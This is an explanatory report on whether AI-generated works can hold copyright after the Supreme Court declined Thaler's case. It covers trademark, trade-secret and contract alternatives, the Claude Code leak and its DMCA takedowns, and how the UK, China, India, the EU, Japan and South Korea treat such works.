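Thaler called the denial a philosophical milestone and was unsure whether he would take further legal action, according to the CNET interview excerpt that Currier (2026) reposted in *A Long-Running AI Copyright Question Gets an Answer*. He said he had confronted the legal system with the question of whether "autonomous computational processes could genuinely originate ideas." CNET also reported that he was certain copyright law, as written, is meant to exclude nonhuman inventors. He had argued the opposite for seven years, so CNET may have dropped a "not."

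Most of the warnings from Thaler's side that appeared in news stories were made before the Court declined to hear the case. For example, The Verge quoted his argument, from his October 2025 petition, that the earlier rulings had "created a chilling effect" on people thinking of using AI creatively.

In one of the warmest reactions, the journalist Matt Schimkowitz wrote in Paste Magazine that the justices had "struck a win for artists" by refusing to hear the case. He presumably meant that if a company replaces an illustrator with an image generator, its competitors can use the picture too. But many companies don't want exclusive use of a picture, so this won't matter to them.

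Creators' groups seem to have reacted less. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, lists no 2026 post about the denial among its *Blogs and Articles on Artificial Intelligence*. Its posts that year are about AI companies' use of existing works, as is an opinion piece it published nine days after the denial. The group may have commented in its email alerts, which the list leaves out. Its focus on the use of existing works makes sense, because an illustrator can lose commissions to an image generator whether or not the generator's output has copyright.

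Film studios and game companies had little at stake in Thaler's case, since nearly everything they sell still has human writers, performers or editors. Marketers had more at stake. Webber's headline about the Supreme Court included the words "For Marketers, That's the Good News," and the title of Webber's web page calls the public domain "the safe bet." A marketer who reuses a purely AI-generated picture owes its maker nothing, but if the picture shows a recognizable cartoon character that belongs to somebody else, the character's owner could sue.

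*Thaler Is Dead. The AI Copyright Argument Isn't*, a post on the software blog The Build, observed that the case had left open the questions that affect working developers.

### What a copier can take

*AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes how some people now announce on social media that they will copy popular AI videos and songs because they believe such works have no copyright. Guadamuz, a legal academic, gives the example of a viral video by the AI artist Antrofrog, in which a character uses an umbrella to fix various problems to the tune of "Smooth Operator." Copying the video would be riskier than these people think, partly because the song has its own owners. Guadamuz also suspects that many characters of this kind would qualify for copyright because their makers designed them by traditional methods and used AI only to animate them, which a viewer can't tell from watching.

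Guadamuz thinks many of these creators don't mind, because they want attention more than control. Some offer their characters for reuse. Businesses usually mind more than these creators do.

Suppose a bicycle company asks an AI system for a picture of a heron riding a bicycle beside a canal and leaves the heron unedited. A staff designer paints a row of crooked houses behind the heron, writes a twelve-line poem, adds a three-word slogan and the company's logo, and arranges everything as a poster. A rival bicycle company wants to copy the poster.

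| What the rival copies | Copyright claim | Trademark claim |
|---|---|---|
| The heron alone | None | Possible, if buyers already connect the heron with the first company |
| The painted houses | Yes, if they are creative enough | Unlikely |
| The poem | Yes | Unlikely |
| The slogan | Probably none, because it is too short | Possible, if buyers connect it with the company |
| The whole poster | Yes, for the houses and the poem, and probably for the layout | Yes, if the rival keeps the logo and could mislead buyers |

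The company owns the copyright in the designer's work because the designer is its employee. To sue over the poster, it would first have to apply for registration and disclaim the heron. If the rival copies only the heron, the company has no copyright claim. It also can't honestly send a takedown notice, and a sender who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can owe damages.

The company can keep using the heron, but it has lost exclusivity. That hardly matters for a six-week sale. If the company wants the heron as its mascot for ten years, it would do better to have someone draw it.

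### What "you own the output" means

Many AI services tell users that they own the output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assigns outputs to its users under both its consumer and commercial terms, according to Evren's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote?*, an article on AI coding tools.

An assignment clause transfers whatever rights the company has, without promising that it has any. If the output has no human author, the company never had a copyright to transfer. Thaler's claim to have acquired the Creativity Machine's copyright failed for the same reason.

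The clause is still useful because it stops the AI company from claiming its customer's output. But a rival who copies the heron never agreed to those terms, so the bicycle company can't enforce them against the rival.

Some providers also promise to defend customers who are sued for infringement over an output. Evren writes that Anthropic makes this promise to its commercial customers and gives narrower protection to people on consumer plans. These promises don't help a customer whose output someone else has copied.

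### Trademarks, secrets and contracts

A trademark is a sign, such as a name, logo or mascot, that tells buyers which company a product comes from. It does not need an author in the copyright sense, so if the bicycle company puts its AI-generated heron on every frame until buyers recognize it, the heron can become a trademark. The company could then stop a rival from using the heron to sell bicycles in a way that would confuse buyers. It probably could not stop someone from printing the heron on a greeting card, since few people would take the card for a bicycle maker's product.

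The Supreme Court has also refused to let trademark law substitute for copyright. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company copied a television series whose copyright had expired, edited it and sold it as its own. The justices held that the company did not have to credit the series' original makers, because the federal trademark statute concerns who produced the goods on sale, not who created the content in them.

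Trade secret law suits some AI output better than copyright does, because it doesn't matter who or what created the information. Shoffner explains in *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* that the holder must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The secrecy must also give it some economic value. A company can protect software on its own servers this way, but not a poster, which is meant to be seen. It also has no claim against a competitor who works out the same thing independently.

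A contract can forbid copying even where copyright doesn't. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license that restricted how buyers used a telephone directory on disk, although the judges assumed that the listings had no copyright. They noted that the license would not affect someone who found the disk on the street. Similarly, the bicycle company could have its printer and advertising agency agree not to reuse the heron, but that agreement wouldn't bind people who simply see the poster. Courts also disagree about when the Copyright Act overrides such contracts.

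### When AI writes the code

Software companies have far more to lose than poster makers. Guadamuz collects several estimates of how much code AI now writes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put it at 20 to 30 percent of the code in the company's repositories in early 2025. Google reported in 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, up from 25 percent in 2024, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman put his company's share at roughly 80 percent. The companies may count differently and have some reason to advertise high numbers, but AI's share is clearly rising.

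Guadamuz argues that if nothing AI writes can have copyright, then software, one of the world's most profitable industries, is in the public domain. He sees this as a reason to doubt this popular view, and suggests that existing law may already be able to deal with the problem. Even on the Copyright Office's strict view, the consequence is less drastic, because most large programs contain years of older, human-written code, and a competitor who copied a whole program would infringe the copyright in that code. But the unprotected share grows as AI replaces the older code.

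Free software would suffer too. Many of its developers use copyleft licenses, which let anyone change and share a program as long as they share their version under the same terms. Developers can enforce this condition because anyone who ignores it infringes their copyright. The Free Software Foundation Europe points out in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) that nobody can apply license terms to code that has no copyright. A company could take such code from a copyleft project, improve it and keep the improvements to itself.

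As of spring 2026, no court had applied the human-authorship requirement to code from an AI coding tool, according to Evren. Applying it to code would involve a complication that doesn't arise with pictures, because many of a programmer's decisions are functional. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the Second Circuit told judges to set aside the parts of a program that copyright doesn't cover, including ideas, elements dictated by efficiency and public-domain material, and then compare what remains. A judge would presumably set aside purely AI-written passages as well.

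Evren's advice to engineers is therefore a little optimistic. Evren is right that choosing a program's architecture, rejecting the AI's suggestions and restructuring its output are evidence of human authorship. But copyright might not cover an engineer's choice of architecture if they picked it because it was the fastest, even if no AI was involved.

### The Claude Code leak

A leak at Anthropic tested what businesses can still protect four weeks after the Supreme Court's denial. On March 31, 2026, the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding tool, as *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported. Users of the code-hosting site GitHub soon copied the 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic responded with takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which gives websites a strong incentive to remove material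 quickly when a copyright owner complains.

The notices were based on the assumption that Anthropic had a copyright in the code. According to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026), Claude Code itself had reportedly written about 90 percent of it. Anthropic's Mike Krieger had gone further, saying that the company's products were "being entirely written by Claude." ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic stop boasting its 100% vibe coded computer programs* (2026) argued that such a program might have no copyright under the Copyright Office's rule on prompts. ("Vibe coding" means describing what a program should do and letting an AI system write it.) But the blog noted that Anthropic's public statements do not show whether AI wrote all 512,000 lines. They also do not show how closely its engineers directed the work, which matters more.

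GitHub acted on the notices without a court's involvement, so nobody had to resolve this. It took down about 8,100 repositories, including many legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published on purpose. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies of it. Jenkins also gives 8,100 as the number of notices, but the figure more plausibly refers to repositories, because by Jenkins's account GitHub received only 2,661 notices in 2025. Those notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 each.

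A company with a doubtful copyright can still benefit a good deal in practice from claiming it, until someone objects. A user whose material is removed can send a counter-notice, and the website then generally restores the material unless the company goes to court. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, thought that Anthropic might prefer not to pursue such cases aggressively, because it would risk a precedent against its own code and the code its customers write with its tools.

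The copy still online at the end of April was a rewrite. Within hours of the leak, a developer named Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rebuild the program's core in another programming language, and published the result as Claw-Code. Ball explains that copyright covers code as written, so studying a program and writing something similar is generally lawful. Protecting what a program does requires a patent, which must have a human inventor.

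Whether Claw-Code is lawful depends on how Jin and Codex made it. In *Altai*, a company discovered it had copied a rival's code, so it had people who had never seen that code rewrite the program. The court found that the new version did not infringe. Lawyers call this method a clean room, and Codex did not follow it if it read the leaked code while rewriting it. But if Claude wrote the original with too little human direction, Anthropic has no copyright for a rewrite to infringe. Anyone could then copy the original, and might be free to copy Claw-Code too.

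Trade secret law may not protect Anthropic's code either. Nolan reported that the company had left nearly 3,000 other files publicly accessible days before the leak, and Shoffner thinks two exposures in a week would make it harder to show that Anthropic took reasonable measures to keep its code secret. That seems fair, though one careless week doesn't prove that a company's precautions were unreasonable overall. The larger problem is that thousands of people now have the code, so little secrecy is left to protect.

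Programmers had a similar argument earlier in 2026 over chardet, a free program that detects how a text file encodes its characters. A developer used Claude to rewrite it and released the result under a more permissive license, claiming that the original copyleft terms no longer applied. Evren reports that the dispute ended without a clear answer. If Claude's version is independent of the old code and Claude wrote it without enough human direction, there may be no copyright in it to license.

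Evren expected a lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft to clarify part of this, but it has not. Anonymous programmers had accused the companies of taking their code from GitHub. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal because the programmers had not given adequate notice of their theory about AI inputs, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. In any case, their complaint concerned code that people had written, not who owns what the AI writes.

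### Songs made with AI

The best-known music disputes also concern what AI companies copy. On July 31, 2026, a German court held that the AI music company Suno had violated copyrights and must disclose the revenue it earned from the violations, as Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026) reported. As of early December, there appeared to be no ruling on whether a song made with such a service can itself be copyrighted.

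The Copyright Office would probably treat a song much as it treats comic books. US law separates the musical work (the tune and any lyrics) from the sound recording. If a songwriter writes the lyrics and an AI system composes the tune and generates the singing, she owns the lyrics. Someone else could release the tune as an instrumental, but anyone who posted the whole song would be copying her words. If she also wrote the tune and sang a demo that remains audible in the result, she could claim much more.

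### Records and contracts

Legal scholars at a Harvard panel on the denial advised people who work with AI to document their own contributions, according to Harvard Law Today's *Copyright law struggling to parse AI's ascendancy*. Software companies are starting to do so. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are recording what their engineers contribute, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets. A company can combine the last two by keeping its server code secret and having people write the code it must give customers.

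Programmers can keep good records with little extra work because they already describe each change in a short note called a commit message. Evren contrasts "Add rate limiting module," which is no evidence of authorship, with a note that the engineer "rejected initial state management approach" and rewrote the error handling from scratch. Evren also recommends keeping prompt logs and design notes that predate the code. An illustrator could similarly keep sketches and unedited outputs, just as Keirsey used a time-lapse video to persuade the Copyright Office.

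Evren notes that design documents and prompt logs may have copyright even if the code doesn't. That copyright wouldn't stop someone from copying only the code, so the records are worth keeping mainly as evidence. They can also hurt the owner's case if, for example, a log shows an engineer accepting 3,000 lines without reading them.

These records matter most when someone wants to buy the company. Evren writes that buyers and investors already ask who or what wrote the code, and scan it for passages that match other people's licensed software. Evren gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how common this is, but buyers have reason to ask because software that competitors may freely copy is worth less.

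Employers have also tried to use contracts to claim more of what their employees make. Evren describes a San Francisco developer who used Claude Code at work and also used it in the evenings to build a fitness app. His employer claimed the app, arguing that the AI had access to company files. Evren considers that argument weak but warns that some employment contracts cover anything an employee makes with company-licensed tools. Such a contract can settle whether the developer or the employer gets the app, but it can't give either of them a copyright in code that no person authored.

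Publishers and advertising agencies rarely make their contracts public, so there is little evidence of how many have added clauses on AI since March 2026. Older clauses may already cover AI-generated work. Publishing agreements commonly make authors promise that a book is original and that they are its sole author, and a novelist who hands in chapters of chatbot text may well break that promise. The professors on the Harvard panel thought the entertainment industry might develop its own norms from outside intellectual property law, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Copyright law 'struggling' to parse AI's ascendancy* (2026). Hollywood already had some rules in the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the studios, under which AI-generated text does not count as a writer's "literary material" and a studio must tell a writer if material it supplies came from AI.

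If the bicycle company had hired an outside agency, it would have needed more than the usual promise to transfer "all rights" in the poster, because the agency could keep that promise and still deliver a heron that anyone can copy. A better contract would require the agency to state which parts a person made, hand over the sketches and working files, and get permission before using AI for anything the company wants exclusive rights to.

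## How do other countries treat works made by AI?

The bicycle company's unedited heron has no copyright in the United States but might have one in the United Kingdom. When Abbott asked the Supreme Court to hear Thaler's case, he argued that China and the United Kingdom "already permit copyright protection for AI-generated works" and that this put Americans at a competitive disadvantage. He cited one section of a British statute and one article about a Chinese court. He described the British statute correctly, though hardly anyone seems to use it. His claim about China is misleading, because courts there have protected AI images only as the work of the people who used the software.

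### Britain's rule for works with no human author

Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author." It treats the person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary" for creating such a work as its author, and the copyright lasts 50 years. Parliament therefore protected works that nobody authored in the ordinary sense, as Thaler wanted American judges to do, but it did not treat the machine as the author.

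The Act doesn't explain what counts as "arrangements necessary," which could describe the work of whoever built the system, whoever may have paid for it, or whoever typed the prompt. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that with a general-purpose AI system, the author will usually be the person who entered the prompt. In the best-known English ruling on the point, *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), the judge had to decide who was the author of the images that a video pool game displayed during play. He chose the programmer over the player because the programmer had devised the game's appearance and rules. The ruling probably doesn't help the developer of an image generator much, because the developer hasn't designed the pictures users will ask for. Thaler would have had no rival claimant in Britain, since he says he built, trained and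 ran the machine himself.

A harder problem is that section 9(3) applies only to original works. When Parliament passed the Act, an English work was original if its author had put skill and labor into it and had not copied it. Judges now ask whether a work is its "author's own intellectual creation," reflecting the author's creative choices and "personal touch." A work with no human author can hardly have a personal touch, so it seems that no work can be both original and without a human author, as the section requires. The UK government thinks a court would be unlikely to decide that the section can never apply, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. But the government acknowledges that nobody knows how a court would define an original work made wholly by a machine.

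The government asked the public about section 9(3) in a consultation that closed in February 2025. Of the people who answered those questions in the online survey, 78 percent opposed keeping the protection. That figure is a poor measure of opinion in the country as a whole, since most responses came from the creative industries and many followed a template. The lack of interest from the section's supposed beneficiaries is better evidence for repeal. Few AI companies gave detailed views, and OpenAI said that repeal would not affect it because it does not claim copyright in what its systems produce. However, of the roughly one-third of respondents who answered a question about their own organizations, 41 percent expected repeal to hurt them at least a little, most commonly because it would cause confusion.

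On March 18, 2026, sixteen days after the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case, the UK government proposed to repeal the protection unless evidence of its value emerges. Stephenson Harwood's *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright* notes that the government set no timetable. Section 9(3) remains law until Parliament acts.

Even after repeal, Britain would protect some purely AI-generated material that has no copyright in the United States. British law gives the producer of a sound recording or film a separate copyright that requires no creativity, so a recording of birdsong qualifies, as does a recording of a song that an AI system composed and sang. There is no such separate copyright for purely AI-generated pictures or text.

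### A portrait made with Stable Diffusion

China has no counterpart to section 9(3). Its best-known ruling on AI images is the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), which applied ordinary copyright law to a picture of a young woman at dusk. Li made the picture in February 2023 with the image generator Stable Diffusion and posted it on the social media platform Xiaohongshu, labeled "AI illustration." A few days later, Liu used it to illustrate a poem. Liu's version lacked the platform's watermark, which included Li's user number.

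Li showed the court how to reproduce the picture. Li asked for a realistic color photograph and described the subject's skin, eyes and reddish-brown plaits, the "golden hour" light and the look of camera film. A second, longer prompt listed things to avoid, mostly copied from an online forum. Li also set the number of steps, the picture's height, how strongly the prompt influenced the result, and the seed. After generating a first image, Li reduced the influence of an add-on model, then changed the seed by one, then added words such as "shy," "elegant" and "cool pose." The fourth image was the picture in dispute, which Liu had used.

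The court accepted that the software had drawn nearly all the lines and colors. But it found that Li had designed the subject through the prompts and the layout through the settings, and that the adjustments reflected Li's "aesthetic choice and personal judgment." At trial, changing the prompts or settings produced different pictures, which the judges took as a sign that different users could express different things.

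The court read Li's four attempts generously. Allen made at least 624 and still could not satisfy the US Copyright Office, which would treat "shy" and "elegant" as ideas. Changing the seed by one also looks a lot like generating another image at random, but the court didn't separate that change from the ones whose effects Li could partly foresee.

The American government compares Allen to a customer who commissions a work, but the Beijing Internet Court drew the opposite conclusion from that comparison. It reasoned that a painter has a will and makes choices that the customer didn't, whereas an AI model has no will and is not a legal person. Since no one else could be the author, the court treated Li as a person using a tool. This reasoning shows that Li is the author if the work has one, but not that Li contributed enough for it to have one. The court needed its finding about the prompts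 and settings to establish that.

The court ruled that the AI model could not be an author, because Chinese law limits authorship to people and organizations. It also ruled out the model's designers, because they had made the tool and not the picture, and their license disclaimed any rights in its output. The court ordered Liu to apologize publicly and pay 500 yuan (about $70), the statutory minimum and a tenth of what Li had asked for.

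### Chinese courts want to see the work

After *Li v. Liu*, a court in Changshu protected an AI-generated image known as the "half heart," according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025). A court in Wuhan protected another image. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, attributes both rulings to the claimants' work in revising their prompts, adjusting settings and choosing among results. The Changshu ruling is the one Abbott cited to the Supreme Court. It supports his claim that AI images can have copyright in China, but not his client's original claim that a picture can have copyright without a human author.

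Chinese courts became stricter in 2025. A designer had posted three Midjourney pictures of chairs, along with her prompt, which asked for a children's chair with a jelly texture in the shape of a cute pink butterfly. Manufacturers discussed a license with her, then used her prompt to generate similar designs and sold chairs based on them. She sued for 200,000 yuan and lost on March 19, 2025, and an appeals court upheld the decision. Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025) explains that she had kept Midjourney's first results unedited and could not get the same chairs when she entered almost the same prompts again.

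The firm's lawyers think this case is consistent with the earlier ones, because all of them required enough human input and only the facts differed. That seems mostly right, but the result of a test of whether someone can recreate a picture depends partly on which software they chose. Li could recreate the picture because Stable Diffusion let Li reuse the seed.

In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court announced that it had refused copyright protection for an AI-generated image of a cat pendant. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* reports that the court still accepted that AI images can have copyright, but required claimants to explain, with evidence, their creative thinking, their prompts and how they selected and modified the results. According to Linklaters' *China*, the claimant's evidence was inadequate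 partly because it was not comparable with the original process. Li had won in the same court two years earlier with a video re-creating the process after the fact.

A Shanghai court held that copyright did not protect six sets of Midjourney prompts, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026). The claimant's prompts were for pictures of jellyfish, mushrooms, koi and other subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha. The holding leaves open whether the pictures themselves could qualify for copyright.

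AI-assisted works that contain a good deal of human writing have done better. In a criminal case in Guangzhou, the defendants had used screen-recording software to copy short dramas made with AI and sold them cheaply online. They argued that the dramas had no copyright because they were automated output. The court disagreed because the makers had supplied original scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts, according to Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying*. The United States would probably protect such dramas too, or at least their scripts.

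None of these rulings settles the law for the whole country. On September 7, 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions to guide judges in AI disputes, but it left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* reports that the court acknowledged significant disagreement during drafting and wanted courts to gain more experience with the question first. Abbott's statement seven months earlier that "China has recognized" copyright in AI images was therefore too strong. Several Chinese courts have recognized it for users who could show what they did to create the images.

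### India offers Thaler the copyright

Thaler also applied to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" in India, in May 2022. There he named DABUS as the author, although his American application for the same picture had named the Creativity Machine. One of his Indian lawyers was Ankit Sahni, whose picture "Suryast" the US Copyright Office refused. (India had registered "Suryast" in 2020 with the RAGHAV app as a co-author, then notified Sahni a year later that it intended to withdraw the registration.)

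Thaler's application had been pending for nearly four years when he asked the Delhi High Court, in *Dr. Stephen L. Thaler versus Union of India & Anr* (2026), to order a decision. India's Copyright Office scheduled a hearing the day before the court considered his petition. The Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, refused the application on August 31, 2026.

The refusal in the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026) was more favorable to Thaler than any American decision had been. A provision India added in 1994 defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the ..." Pandit held that DABUS could not be that person because it is not a legal person. But he found that the picture was original and that Thaler had caused it to be created, so Thaler could be its author.

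Pandit relied on facts that Thaler had never given the US Copyright Office. Thaler now said that he had trained the system on photographs he had taken, along with thesaurus entries and English sentences he had selected, and had written short descriptions linking the words to the pictures. He still maintained that the machine had produced the final image without a prompt. Pandit answered that "autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work." He added that owning or designing a system does not make someone the author of everything it produces, and that authorship requires a sufficient connection with the particular work.

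These facts might not have helped Thaler much in the United States. The US Copyright Office protects a person's own picture if it remains perceptible in the AI's output, as with "Rose Enigma," but Pandit found that Thaler's image did not reproduce anything in the training material. India's test was who was responsible for the picture's existence, which is easier to meet than a test of who determined what it looks like.

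At a hearing in June, Pandit offered to let Thaler name himself as the author, but Thaler declined. His side suggested listing him as the author if the register also recognized DABUS as the generator, much as Germany had allowed for his patent. Pandit would not accept a conditional correction, but left Thaler free to apply again under his own name. The Indian Copyright Office also limited its findings to this picture, so other users of AI can't assume they will be treated the same way.

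### The European Union, Japan and South Korea

Britain inherited its test of an "author's own intellectual creation" from EU law, which still applies it. The UK government thinks wholly AI-generated output is unlikely to meet this test. The EU's Court of Justice restated the test in December 2025, in two joined cases about furniture, *Mio* and *konektra*. It held that a court must find the creative choices in the object itself, and that the author's intentions may be relevant but are not decisive. This suggests that a prompt writer's clear mental picture matters little unless it shows in the result.

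National courts have begun to apply the test to AI. In 2023, a court in Prague refused to protect an image of two people signing a contract, which the claimant had requested from the image generator DALL-E. His only evidence that he was responsible for the image was his own statement. In February 2026, a local court in Munich refused to protect three AI-generated logos because the prompts had left the design to the software, though it accepted that a person's prompts could in principle shape an output enough for it to be protected. Laws differ somewhat within the EU, since Ireland has a rule on computer-generated works much like Britain's.

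Japanese copyright law requires a work to creatively express thoughts or sentiments, and in 2024 the government's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained how this applies to AI. Detailed instructions count in a user's favor if they contain creative expression, but not if they convey only ideas, however long they are. The number of attempts doesn't matter by itself, but repeatedly revising the prompt after checking each result can. Choosing one picture from many is not enough on its own. This is close to the Beijing court's reasoning in *Li v. Liu*, but the Japanese guidance is clearer that generating many images and picking one adds little to a user's claim.

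The guidance does not bind judges. In the most prominent dispute so far, police in Chiba referred a man to prosecutors in November 2025 for allegedly using someone else's AI-generated image on a book cover without permission. The image's maker said he had entered more than 20,000 prompts. The referral shows that investigators thought the image could have copyright, but it is not a court ruling.

South Korea's Copyright Act defines a work as a creative production that expresses *human* thoughts and emotions, so the statute explicitly includes the human requirement that Thaler spent years litigating in the United States. In June 2025, the government and the Korea Copyright Commission issued guidance that excludes purely AI-generated output from registration but allows people to register what they creatively added. The Commission had already registered *AI Suro's Wife*, a film made with AI-generated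 pictures and voices, as a compilation, much as the US Copyright Office had treated the pictures in *Zarya of the Dawn*.

### How much direction is enough?

None of these countries treats a machine as an author. They differ on how much a person must do, and on whether that person must shape the picture or only cause it to be made. The table compares how each country would probably treat two users. One types a short prompt and keeps the first picture. The other spends days revising prompts toward a particular scene and keeps a record, but doesn't edit the result by hand.

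| Place | Short prompt, first picture | Many revised prompts, with a record |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No under the Copyright Office's rules; *Allen v. Perlmutter* may test them |
| United Kingdom | Possibly, under section 9(3) | Possibly, as an ordinary work or under section 9(3) |
| China | Probably not | Often yes, though the top court has not decided |
| India | Unclear; the user must have caused the particular work | Probably |
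| European Union | Probably not | Possibly, if the user's choices show in the picture |
| Japan | Probably not | Possibly |
| South Korea | Probably not | Uncertain; editing or arranging the output is safer |

Abbott could fairly have told the justices that the United States is unusually strict about people who write prompts. That would have been a good argument for Allen but a poor one for Thaler, whose American application said that no person had done even as much as Li did. Only the British and Indian rules would easily have helped Thaler, and both would have required him to claim authorship himself.

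### Protected abroad but not at home

Copyright is national, so a picture can have copyright in one country and none in another. The Berne Convention, a treaty with about 180 members including every country in the table, links these national laws without making them the same. Each member must give authors from other member countries the same rights it gives its own, and can't require them to register first. Under Article 5(2), those rights are "independent of the existence of protection in the country of origin."

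So an American who makes a picture the way Li did can sue someone who copies it in China, even if the US Copyright Office has refused to register it. Pandit followed the same principle in Thaler's Indian case, assessing his picture under Indian law even though it was first published in the United States, where the courts had already ruled against him.

The Berne Convention does not define "author," and many scholars think it means a human being. If they are right, Berne doesn't oblige Britain to protect a foreign work with no human author, although section 9(3) may protect it anyway. Berne also lets members end a foreign work's copyright when it expires in its home country, but it is unclear how that rule applies to a work that never had copyright there. Britain avoids this question by applying its own fixed term to all computer-generated works. If Thaler's picture qualified for protection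 in Britain, its copyright would last until the end of 2062.

Li might well lose a copyright suit over the portrait in the United States. If an American magazine printed it without permission, Li could sue without applying to the Copyright Office first, because that requirement covers only US works. But the judge would very probably use American law to decide whether the portrait has a copyright, and a Chinese ruling that Li is the author would not bind the judge. In *Itar-Tass v. Russian Kurier* (1998), the Second Circuit used Russian law to decide who owned articles from Russian newspapers, but nobody doubted that human journalists had written them.

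This weakens Abbott's argument about competition. Chinese artists get no more protection for AI images in the United States than Americans do, and Americans can claim the same protection in China as Chinese artists. The American rule disadvantages anyone who sells work in the United States, whatever their nationality. It probably affects Americans more, since most of them sell mainly at home. The bicycle company could do nothing about a shop in New York selling posters of its heron. It could try to stop a shop in London from selling them, though it would have to persuade an English judge that section 9(3) still works.

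## Should the law protect works that no human authored?

The UK government wants to end Britain's protection for works with no human author, while Thaler's supporters want the United States to introduce such protection. Their case is about policy as much as law, and hardly anyone answered the policy arguments in the Supreme Court. Crouch (2026) observed in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case* that the US government relied entirely on the statute and avoided the arguments about innovation and the economy. The best replies come from Judge Millett, the Copyright Office and a group of economists the Office convened.

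### The case for protection

Some people defend copyright by arguing that authors deserve to own what they labor to make, or that a work expresses its author's personality. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues conceded in their brief that these theories are "not as applicable to AI." Their case therefore depends on the other usual defense, that exclusive rights encourage people to create.

Abbott made the same argument in his petition. The Supreme Court has often described payment to authors as a means of benefiting the public, so in his view it doesn't matter that nobody can reward a machine. The people who build and run creative machines do respond to money, and he argued that they lose their financial reason to create and publish the output if anyone may copy it. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues added that "free-riders" would exploit other people's investments, and that cautious companies might move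 to countries with more generous laws. But a company would gain little by moving, since it can already claim copyright in those countries without leaving the United States.

The present rule also rewards people who hide their use of AI. Abbott has made this point since he first asked the Copyright Office to reconsider. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel put it more formally in a chapter of Lutes's *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (2025), published by the Copyright Office. An applicant has enough reason to be honest only if the penalty for lying, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the benefit. Suppose a copyright is worth $500 to an illustrator, and hiding the AI's role would cost her $10,000 if anyone found out. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent, the expected cost of lying is only $100. She would be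 $400 better off on average if she lied, and that gain will grow if AI-generated pictures become harder to detect.

Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues also argued that the rule hurts small businesses and independent artists, including disabled artists. Their example is Sean Aaberg, who designed images for the board game *Dungeon Degenerates* and used generative AI to continue his career after a stroke. But Aaberg has his own artistic vision, so his case supports giving more credit to people who direct AI systems. Congress or the courts could do that without protecting works that nobody authored.

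### Do cheap works need copyright?

Millett answered that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that people like Thaler can still seek rights in works they make with AI's help. The first point is true but doesn't answer Abbott, who was talking about the machines' owners. The second is better, but how much it helps those people depends on how much AI help they can use and still get copyright. Jason Allen, who entered at least 624 prompts, has so far received none.

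The economists' reply is more convincing because it applies to the owners too. Copyright is useful mainly because many works are expensive to create and cheap to copy. Suppose an illustrator spends 20 hours on a picture, values her time at $50 an hour, and makes $2 on each print. She has to sell 500 prints to recover her $1,000. A rival who copies the picture doesn't have that cost and can undercut her, so without copyright she may decide not to draw it. If an AI system produces a picture for ten cents, selling one print more than recovers the cost.

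Copyright also lets the owner charge more than a copy costs to make, so some people who would have enjoyed the work or built on it go without. The public gains from copyright only if it leads to works that would not otherwise exist. Reimers and Waldfogel concluded that if AI-generated works are cheap enough to produce, copyright in them would do more harm than good, even if the works are valuable. They called the question of whether production is that cheap "largely unstudied."

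Some AI-generated works are expensive to make. A studio might generate thousands of clips to find forty that fit together. But most of that money pays for people's time, and the studio can already claim copyright in how its staff select and arrange the clips. Someone who searches through thousands of generated pictures and publishes one still has no such claim, because the Copyright Office does not treat that choice as authorship.

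### Building, running and publishing

Copyright in AI output could encourage people to build AI systems, run them, or publish the output, and it would probably affect these activities very differently. Both sides tend to treat these incentives as the same.

Copyright in AI output would do little to encourage companies to build AI systems. They can already charge customers for using their systems, and can protect those systems with patents, software copyright and trade secrets. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the AI company Hugging Face said that the hope of copyright in output drives "very little to no innovation" in the field. There may still be some effect, because customers might pay more for a system if they could own what it makes. Copyright in output would also matter more to someone like Thaler, who built his own machine and claims its output for himself.

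Copyright would probably do even less to encourage people to run the systems. A shop that needs a poster for next week's sale will generate one whether or not its rivals can copy it.

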